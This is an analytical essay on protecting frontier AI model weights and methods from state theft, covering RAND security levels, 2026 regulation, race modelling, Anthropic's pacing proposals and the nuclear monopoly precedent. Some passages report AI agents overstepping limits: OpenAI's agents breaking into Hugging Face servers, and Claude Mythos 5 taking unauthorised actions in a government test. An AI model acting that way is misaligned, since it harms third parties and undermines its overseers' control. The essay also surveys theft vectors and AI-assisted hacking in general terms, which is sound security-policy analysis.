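The ratings are the authors' judgements. They couldn't find enough public data on security performance to say which existing rules work best.

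Compulsory standards address close races most directly, because domestic competitors must accept similar delays. In RAND's illustration, the strictest rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours. Government experts also try to break into their systems, and these tests could also reveal thefts the companies had missed. Fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and can grow daily, for example by $5 million, up to a limit such as 2 percent of annual revenue.

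Such fines might not be enough in a winner-takes-all race. The company that loses little from theft gives up about 12 percent of the prize's value when it adopts the programme alone, and a fine of 2 percent of one year's revenue could be far less than that. The regulator in RAND's illustration can also halt training until a company fixes critical problems. This is a stronger threat because it takes away the time the company hoped to save.

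Strict rules could also slow American companies relative to foreign ones and keep small companies out of the market. Such rules also need constant upkeep. The government went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose.

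Making security a condition of federal contracts is easier to accept, since a company can decline the work. But a company that expects to win the race to superintelligence may not care much about a contract. Companies can already supply models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying all the same controls to the internal development systems that hold their unreleased models.

Industry certification could suit AI because there are few frontier developers and their experts could write practical standards. Its weakness is enforcement. Mitch and colleagues conclude from the electricity and payment card industries that even industry-led schemes depend on powers authorised by government. Certificates can also be misleading. In the card industry, some scanning tools missed known weaknesses, and insecure companies passed.

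Voluntary collaboration is most useful for making security cheaper. Brundage wants governments to fund research that every company can use. One priority is confidential computing, which uses features built into chips to protect a model's weights while it is running. Another is openly published software designs that let employees work with a model without being able to copy it.

Suppose such research shortened the delay, so that the programme lowered the chance of winning only from 60 to 55 percent. The company in the closer race would then expect 50.6 with security and 36 without it, so it would adopt the programme voluntarily. The company that loses little from theft would still expect less with security (54.5) than without it (57). Security that causes less delay can therefore solve the problem of underspending in close races, but a company may still need a legal duty or a subsidy before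 it will prevent losses that fall on others.

### What the law requires in late 2026

American federal policy is closest to voluntary collaboration. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), explains that the order also invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models, subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements. Tom's Hardware reports that the order's section on frontier models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. The AI Now Institute objects that the government shares the details of its voluntary review process only with the companies taking part.

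In September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence may let the industry create its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). This would resemble RAND's industry certification. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective but needs government collaboration.

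Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards. Judging by the title, the auditors' task is safety, and an auditor who checks whether a model misbehaves won't necessarily check whether a spy could copy it.

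Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None has become law, and most of the strongest bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The bills focus mainly on what models might do, although such a regulator could later enforce security standards. A separate bipartisan bill would provide for federal guidance on distillation, one form of copying (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

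California and the European Union already impose some security duties on AI developers. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

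Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they must state which attackers they intend to withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but the Code doesn't explicitly list foreign intelligence services. A company could probably meet both California's and the EU's rules without being able to keep out a determined state.

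## Whether a model can be protected from a state

Neither California nor the European Union tells AI developers how to keep out a foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) tries to establish what such a service can do and what would stop it, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry.

### The five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each security level is the protection a company would need against one class:

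| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and company insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
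| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders at level 3, such as a disgruntled researcher, have far less money than a criminal group but already have access. States can do more than their budgets suggest because they can intercept communications and reuse tools that took them decades to build. They also have large staffs. RAND cites testimony in which the FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

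Level 4 protection should stop most standard operations by leading states. RAND is more cautious about level 5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. Even defences that stop most operations may let one through, because the leading states can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's defences stop 90 percent of these operations and a state tries ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Real attempts will often fail for the same reason, which lowers the figure, but a company can't assume that stopping one attack means it will stop the next.

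RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. Some exploit software flaws, stolen passwords or weaknesses peculiar to AI systems. Others target suppliers, people (by bribery, extortion or sending a spy to apply for a job) or the building itself, including by armed break-in. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. The experts thought eight were probably feasible only for states. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company with flawless software could still lose its weights to a spy on its staff.

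The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed least about the top two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Testing can't easily settle this, because a company can pay ten good hackers to attack it for several months but can't reproduce an attack by a thousand specialists with a billion dollars and the powers of a government.

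### Why weights are easier to guard than methods

A model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes. Hardly anyone needs direct access to that file, because customers and most researchers only send the model requests and receive its answers. Brundage sees this as the main reason for optimism, since a company can limit how much data leaves the building without stopping people from using the model.

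Suppose the file is two terabytes and the equipment lets only ten gigabytes a day out of the data centre. A thief who secretly used the entire allowance would need 200 days to copy the file. In the running example, the rival could build an equal model itself in six months, so the theft would gain it nothing. If the rival needed fifteen months, perhaps because it was short of chips, the theft would still save it more than eight months.

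Such a limit is much harder to set for a popular product. If a billion people each receive 1,000 words a week, at about six bytes a word, the answers alone come to six terabytes, three times the size of the file. The company could spread this traffic over many data centres and check that it looks like ordinary text. Still, tight limits best suit an unreleased model, which is often what a state would most like to steal. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits; some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

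Limits on outgoing data can't protect a method that fits in a sentence, because an employee can memorize it. A two-terabyte file is about twenty billion times the size of a hundred-character sentence. Methods are also harder to protect because more people need to know them than need access to the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's work to algorithmic insights in 2026, with help from 20 experts. They list 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them from the earlier work on weights. The six additions include getting an employee to talk, learning from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their five insight security levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker.

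The experts worried most about spying through people. They also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A company's own AI can be another weakness, because a coding assistant with access to all the code may show one team's secrets to another. A company can aim for different security levels for different assets. It might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights.

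### What the top levels demand

At level 5, a company would keep its weights, except for the copies that serve customers, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody could go near the machines unsupervised. RAND calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at level 4 and two at level 3, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the rest. In 2024 it concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible". Some of the equipment didn't exist, including a device that could run a model without ever releasing its weights, as existing hardware does with cryptographic keys.

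Protecting insights would change daily life at the company much more. At level 4, researchers would work in soundproofed, shielded rooms with no wireless internet and no outside devices. They would have to report personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and let the company review their social media posts. They would also have to take holidays, partly because a colleague covering for them may notice something odd. They could use AI coding assistants only if these ran on the company's own machines.

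Level 5 would also end remote work on the protected insights, and might require researchers to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments. That limit could slow research more than any of the personal restrictions, since AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Experts who wanted strict measures and those who stressed the drawbacks mostly agreed that the threat was real and the drawbacks severe, but disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth them.

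The specialised buildings alone can take years to construct and accredit. A company also needs time to vet its staff and to set up separate suppliers for its most secret compartments, so that a state tampering with one supplier doesn't reach everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need the top security levels to start this work now.

They need some things that only a government can provide. It decides who gets a security clearance and which buildings can hold top-secret material, and its intelligence services know about foreign operations that never become public. But government control doesn't guarantee security. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the American government's personnel office, as Brundage points out, and RAND lists severe breaches at American intelligence agencies.

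### Where developers stand in late 2026

Attack Surface AI's estimate that frontier companies are at roughly level 3 is loose because RAND did not intend its original benchmarks as a complete standard that an auditor could check. A RAND researcher presented a standard for level 3 at a government workshop in July 2026, according to the agenda published by NIST (2026), the American standards agency. When Brundage wrote in early 2025, the companies didn't claim to be able to stop states. Some said they were gradually working towards it, and others weren't trying.

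The best public evidence about a developer's actual defences comes from a break-in at OpenAI on July 25, 2026. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, carried it out and describe it in *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026). They combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with another in OpenAI's sign-in system. This let them take over employees' ChatGPT accounts, some of which had access to OpenAI's internal code. They reached the code less than 72 hours after their first discovery.

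To prove it without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to the code, and then stopped. They had already reported the problem, and also contacted friends at OpenAI. OpenAI fixed its part about 14 hours after the first report and later paid them $6,500. It said the payment covered only the flaw in its own systems, because its rules explicitly excluded testing the forum, which another company hosts.

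On RAND's scale, three people who had been studying AI companies for a few months fall somewhere between the second and third classes of attacker. Their success is hard to reconcile with level 3 protection for OpenAI's insights. It doesn't show that they could have taken the weights, because they stopped after proving they could reach the code. The quick repair is only partly reassuring, because a real thief wouldn't have reported the flaw to OpenAI.

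Attackers had got into OpenAI's systems before. In 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details about the design of its AI, but didn't reach the systems that held the code, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. In May 2026 malware on two employees' devices gave attackers access to a small number of internal code storage systems. OpenAI found no evidence that this affected its core systems or technology, according to *OpenAI Confirms Security Breach Linked to AI Malware Campaign*.

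In all three cases the intruders reached messages or code, and there is no sign that they reached weights. This is consistent with weights being easier to guard, but someone may have copied weights without anyone noticing. All three cases involve OpenAI, so they are little evidence of whether Anthropic or Google is any safer.

### What AI has changed

Hacktron's researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to find the flaw in the forum's software, but they couldn't build a reliable attack with it. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they had a working attack overnight, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026). OpenAI reports similar progress in its own models. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated cyber operation in seven out of ten attempts, compared with two out of ten for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts is a small sample, but both examples suggest that newer models are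 better at carrying out cyberattacks.

This undermines any security rating that is a year or two old. RAND estimated in 2024 what an attacker could do with a given budget. If AI now lets an attacker do for $10,000 what used to cost $1 million, a company that was safe from a $10,000 attack in 2024 may not be safe from one today with the same defences. States benefit too, though probably less, because they already employ the kind of experts whose work AI makes cheaper.

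Defenders have the same tools. OpenAI's researchers used one of its specialised models to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff used AI to reconstruct the break-in from about 17,600 logged events. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so they ran an open-weight Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM 5.2, on their own machines, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes.

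In August OpenAI gave more security companies access to its models, to close what its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) calls a "growing defense gap". OpenAI has an interest in describing the problem this way, since it supplies the models. In November it announced that researchers from another company, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's own defences. Four days later it announced that Hacktron would test the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

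OpenAI also raised its maximum reward for reporting a flaw to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That should attract more honest researchers, but it won't outbid a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite market prices of up to $2.5 million for a single unknown flaw in widely used software.

A frontier developer has one real advantage over most companies because it can search its own systems for flaws with a new model before any outsider has access to it. But finding flaws faster helps only if someone also repairs them. The forum flaw was in image software that neither OpenAI nor the forum's maker had written. The software's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but the correction hadn't reached the version the forum used. Detection can also be slow. OpenAI acknowledged it could have responded sooner to early signs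 of trouble before its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The clearest change so far in 2026 is that small teams can carry out attacks that used to require larger teams. Defenders may catch up as they repair the flaws that AI finds. That would protect weights more than insights, because fixing code doesn't prevent employees from disclosing what they know.

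### Whether it is worth attempting

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider it implausible that an American AI project could be secure against a superpower, and think that trying would be self-defeating. It would take years, they argue, and American companies depend on researchers from abroad. A company that dismissed everyone who couldn't get a clearance might lose the very people who gave it a lead. (They also argue that hardening would provoke rivals.)

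Brundage half-jokingly calls people with views like these "security doomers". He agrees that protecting everything would cost too much, and he would leave many algorithmic secrets exposed. But he thinks companies can protect the weights of their most capable models. In his plan, the weights can't leave a data centre unless several people approve. Equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only certain kinds of data, up to a daily limit. Guards watch anyone who goes near the chips, and well-funded teams of hackers test the system repeatedly.

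Brundage's best precedent is the private keys that secure internet traffic. Some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely protect them while billions of people rely on them every day. The comparison is imperfect because a key can stay inside one small device, whereas a large model has to run on many chips at once. Confidential computing, the chip feature meant to protect weights in use, couldn't yet handle the largest commercial models when he wrote. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed it was the right next step.

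Brundage's plan largely answers the objection about foreign researchers. If only a few dozen people can access the weights, the company has to vet only those people thoroughly, and everyone else can keep using the model through a restricted interface. RAND's experts disagreed about whether to cut access that far. Some said the weights could never be secure otherwise, and others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

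Brundage wants theft to cost much more than building an equivalent model. The Stuxnet attack, in which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and he expected training runs to cost more than that before long. Comparing the two costs would be a good test if the thief only wanted to save money, but a state that is six months behind in a race also wants to catch up sooner, and it may pay more for a stolen model today than for its own model in six months.

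Protecting only the weights would still help the leader a lot. A rival that stole only the methods would need about three months to train its own model, so in the running example the leader would keep half its lead. If progress during a recursion were ten times faster than today, the leader would make thirty months of progress at today's speed in those three months.

The objection about time is harder to answer. The Security Level 5 Task Force, which brings companies and government together, is trying to make the highest security level achievable. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said the task force wanted to give American AI companies the option of level 5 within three years, by May 2028. Its more than 50 participants include decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

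Thiergart presented the group's proposed requirements for data centres at the NIST workshop in July 2026. The government's own work was at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a first draft on threats and gaps in protection, appeared that month, and NIST took comments on it until late September. Companies would still have to build or convert data centres to meet any resulting requirements.

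If the AI Futures Project is right that AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive in 2027, level 5 will probably come too late for the first such model. If Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is closer to the truth, there is plenty of time to reach it. A company that takes the earlier date seriously can't wait for a finished standard. It could start with the model whose theft would harm it most, keeping that model off the market and running it in a single data centre with a tight limit on outgoing data.

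## Whether better security intensifies the race

Better security could intensify the race by making it matter more who wins. If the loser can steal the winner's model, the winner won't have sole access to it for long, so the winner gains less and the loser falls less far behind. Securing the model protects the winner's advantage, which gives both developers more reason to hurry. This possible side effect doesn't show that better security does more harm than good.

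### Theft in the 2013 race model

Adding theft to the 2013 race model gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. (The extension is an illustration, not a result from the original paper.) In that model the winner gets 1 if its AI works, and the loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Suppose the loser obtains a copy of the winner's working AI with probability q, and that having a copy is as good as winning. The loser then expects:

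q + (1 − q)(1 − e) = 1 − e(1 − q)

The teams therefore behave as if enmity were e(1 − q). With two teams, µ = 1.5 and e = 1, the risks of disaster are:

| Chance of theft (q) | Effective enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

If no team knows anyone's capability, a one in four chance of theft is enough to eliminate the risk of disaster. But real developers know something about their own progress and their rivals', and with that knowledge the same chance of theft removes less than a fifth of the risk. A large improvement in security would still have a large effect. If every team's capability were public, cutting the chance of theft from 50 percent to zero would raise the risk of disaster from 30 to 52 percent.

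These figures probably exaggerate how much theft calms a race, because they are based on both teams getting the full prize after a theft. If each got half, the chance of theft would have to reach 40 percent before teams with no information took full precautions. If a theft made the prize worthless to both, theft wouldn't calm the race at all.

The effect of better security on the race also depends on who the thief is. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are in a winner-takes-all race and China will steal from whichever wins. The loser gets nothing whether or not the theft succeeds, so the threat of theft doesn't make either company more willing to lose. Better protection against China could intensify the race between the US and China, but it would barely affect the race between the two companies.

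A thief may also be less careful than the developer it robs. Suppose q is 0.25, no team has any information, and a stolen copy has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is then about 23 percent, almost as high as with perfect security. Some of this risk comes from accidents by the thief. The rest comes from the teams cutting their precautions again, because a copy that may ruin everyone is a poor substitute for winning. If a stolen copy is more than about 54 percent likely to cause a disaster, the race is more dangerous with theft than with perfect security. More thieves would add to the danger. If three developers hold the same model and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 27 percent.

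### A secure lead as time to spend

All this assumes the theft happens after someone has won. A theft during the race has nearly the opposite effect, because it narrows the leader's advantage. In the 2013 model with public information and e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40 percent risk of disaster. If theft lets the rival close half of that gap, the risk rises to 70 percent.

Better security could instead ease the race, because a leader whose lead is safe can slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that AI companies in democracies can slow only by as much as they lead Chinese projects (reported in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Harjas warns that a lead doesn't make slowing down possible if China can steal it at any time.

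In the running example, if the leader halves its speed while its rival continues at full speed, the rival closes the six-month gap in twelve months. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival's progress depends partly on distilling the leader's models, and that blocking distillation slows the rival to three-quarters speed. The leader can now work at half speed for twenty-four months before the rival catches up. Security here both protects the lead and makes it shrink more slowly.

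The blog post *America First* takes this idea further, arguing that if Chinese developers mainly copy American models, they will slow down when the American models do, so the United States could slow the whole field without a treaty. The post admits that this is speculation and that Chinese teams have also invented several techniques that American companies now use. It also works only if American companies slow their releases. If they kept racing internally, they would keep their lead, but the dangers of their unreleased models would remain.

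A lead may provide much less time than is needed to make advanced AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but most estimates of the American lead are shorter than that. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

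The American advantage in chips could increase the time available. Astral Codex Ten estimates that having ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. Parrack suggests that the United States could still extend its lead if it used, for example, twice as much compute as China for AI research and the rest of its compute for safety, security and ordinary products. This advantage would remain after a theft, since a thief can't copy chips.

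### The pacing debate of 2026

Amodei used to doubt that slowing down was possible. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He still considered a slowdown basically impossible in January 2026, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026).

By September he had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

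1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A slower race would suit a leader that wants to stay ahead, so competitors have reason to be suspicious even if Amodei is sincere.

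Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage" and approves of Trump's reply to Amodei that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy thinks there are two ways to win: reach superintelligence first, or publish the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. These require opposite policies on theft, because a company that wants the whole world to use its weights has no reason to guard them.

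In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei still rejected a complete pause, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. But he called for laws that would let the government block dangerous models, and for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve its successors.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. This is the clearest public case of a frontier developer giving up time for protection against theft. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely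 more than a few months apart.

Lifland thinks the delay sets Anthropic back far less than this. Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, although Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The delay would then slow AI very little while still giving Anthropic time to improve security. Suppose again that a theft would erase only two months of a six-month lead. The same security programme that shortened the expected lead when it took a month of progress would, if it took three days, lengthen it from 5 months to about 5.5. But six weeks of work may not reduce the risk that much, since protection against the most capable states takes years to build.

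### Whether the leaders have slowed

The leading companies have delayed particular models and training runs, but there is little sign that AI progress overall has slowed. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI also cancelled a model's release. These decisions were mostly reactions to accidents, and they don't show that a secure lead makes companies more careful.

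Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that estimate is right, Anthropic is still moving much faster than before, even with one training run delayed. Anthropic also warned investors that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026).

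Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence while encouraging better safety practices. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. If so, the companies could already slow down more than they have, and competition with each other holds them back as much as fear of China does. Abu Baker argues that a slowdown of about a month wouldn't endanger the American lead and would require only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to agree.

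The waiting period might slow them more. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from a model of a process that hasn't happened yet.

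One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that Chinese developers have begun to fall behind because American companies have made distillation harder, and that the American companies are now less worried about them catching up. If that is right, better security has already helped make a slowdown more feasible. But the commenter is guessing at the companies' motives, and Amodei's explanation emphasises accidents and the speed of automated research.

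### What secrecy does to trust

Another commenter asked whether anyone could tell if the six-week delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished training a group of models and planned to spend those weeks refining them anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Strict security would make that less likely, because dividing secrets among small teams leaves fewer people who know what the whole company is doing.

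Secrecy about progress can calm a rival, as in the 2013 model, or alarm it, as in the missile race of the late 1950s. A country that expects to be behind may overestimate how far ahead a secret American project is, and might even try to sabotage it. Bauschard warns that China could respond to an overwhelming American lead by deciding it must act before the lead becomes permanent. A company can reduce this danger by guarding its weights while publishing how capable its models are. Protecting methods is harder to combine with openness, because explaining why a model improved may reveal how to copy it.

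OpenAI has published a measure of its base models' perplexity over time and suggested it as an aid to pacing, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling number indicates progress without revealing how the models were trained. But outsiders have to trust that OpenAI has included its best models.

Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors regulators place in some banks, could check such claims from inside the company. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed shows that outsiders with enough access can learn something important without making the company's methods public. But each evaluator is also another insider a spy could bribe or hack, so the company has to vet evaluators as carefully as its own researchers. And China may not trust evaluators chosen by an American company, any more than Americans would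 trust ones chosen by a Chinese company.

A pacing agreement might fail even if both sides could verify it. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten trade restrictions to get China to accept an agreement that binds both sides. Better security could help, because if China couldn't steal American models, it would lose an alternative to negotiating. But better security could also make China more determined to build its own models, especially if the agreement offers it no share of the benefits.

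### Which effect is stronger

Better security is most likely to intensify a race if the thief is the main competitor, if the thief would otherwise get a usable copy soon after the winner finished, and if both could accept that outcome. It is most likely to make a race safer if theft would otherwise happen earlier, if the thief would be careless, or if the leader would use a protected lead to slow down.

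In late 2026, better security probably has little effect on the motive to race. The American companies are racing one another as well as China, and a company that lost to an American rival would be no better off if China stole the winner's model. China also can't count on a stolen model to make it an equal, because it has far fewer chips. The benefit for safety is so far mostly potential, because the companies have used very little of their lead to slow down.

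Both effects would grow if the American government merged the companies into one project. The project could slow down without losing ground to a domestic competitor, but China would face a single opponent and could no longer share in its success through theft.

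## What the nuclear precedent shows

People who expect a winner-takes-all race to advanced AI often compare it with the race to build the atomic bomb. The comparison is useful because we know how that race turned out. The United States built the first atomic bombs through a single national project, the Manhattan Project, with British help, and for four years no other country had any. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project, tested its own bomb in August 1949.

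### Four years with the only bombs

The United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, from six in 1945 to 235 in 1949, but in both series most of the growth came in 1948 and 1949.

The bombs were also hard to use. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a history of the period, says that until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American aircraft could carry them, and these needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 people took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare two a day, so 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took command of the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack. No crew hit the target,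 and half the simulated bombs missed by more than 10,100 feet, or about three kilometres.

In May 1949 a committee of officers including Harmon and Rice estimated in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. They thought the bombing would make most Soviet people more willing to fight, and that the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe.

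Even this estimate was probably optimistic, because the committee had to assume that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. Its judgement about morale was less certain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, considered this judgement an informed opinion on a question nobody could answer firmly.

American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months. The Soviet Union could therefore threaten something the United States valued highly without an atomic bomb.

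### Why the United States didn't attack

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, one of the best known, hoped a threat of war would be enough to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy (Perkins 1994). Winston Churchill, then out of office, also favoured preventive war, according to the Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon. So did General Orval Anderson, who ran the Air War College and regularly lectured on the subject.

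Historians disagree about how common such views were. The Pentagon report calls it remarkable how few responsible people even raised the possibility. Gentile writes that the idea became widespread, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans liked to think they never struck first. Both accounts could be right if officers voiced such views in private but not in public.

*NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy paper from April 1950, set out the government's reasons for rejecting preventive war. It argued that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia. A surprise attack would also be "repugnant to many Americans", and a stable peace would be difficult to build afterwards. The paper was written after the first Soviet atomic test, so it is only indirect evidence of what officials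 thought during the US monopoly.

The Office of Net Assessment report treats the moral objection as the most important. It gives less weight to the argument that America had too few bombs, because the government could have built more. According to Department of Energy figures, the government built only four in 1947. A government that believed it had a decisive but temporary advantage would surely have built them faster.

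American officials also hoped to keep the bomb from spreading by other means. They tried to buy up the world's known uranium. In 1946 they proposed the Baruch Plan, under which the United Nations would have controlled nuclear industry everywhere and the United States would have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected it. Many American scientists overestimated how long a Soviet bomb would take, so the decision seemed less urgent than it was.

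### What the monopoly achieved

The American nuclear monopoly may have made Stalin more cautious. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and waterways between western Germany and West Berlin, hoping to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. The Americans and British supplied the city by air. Soviet forces mostly left the planes alone and didn't even jam their radar. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

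*The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes part of this restraint to fear of the American bomb, but acknowledges little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response when making their decisions about Berlin. Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war, since the last one had devastated his country.

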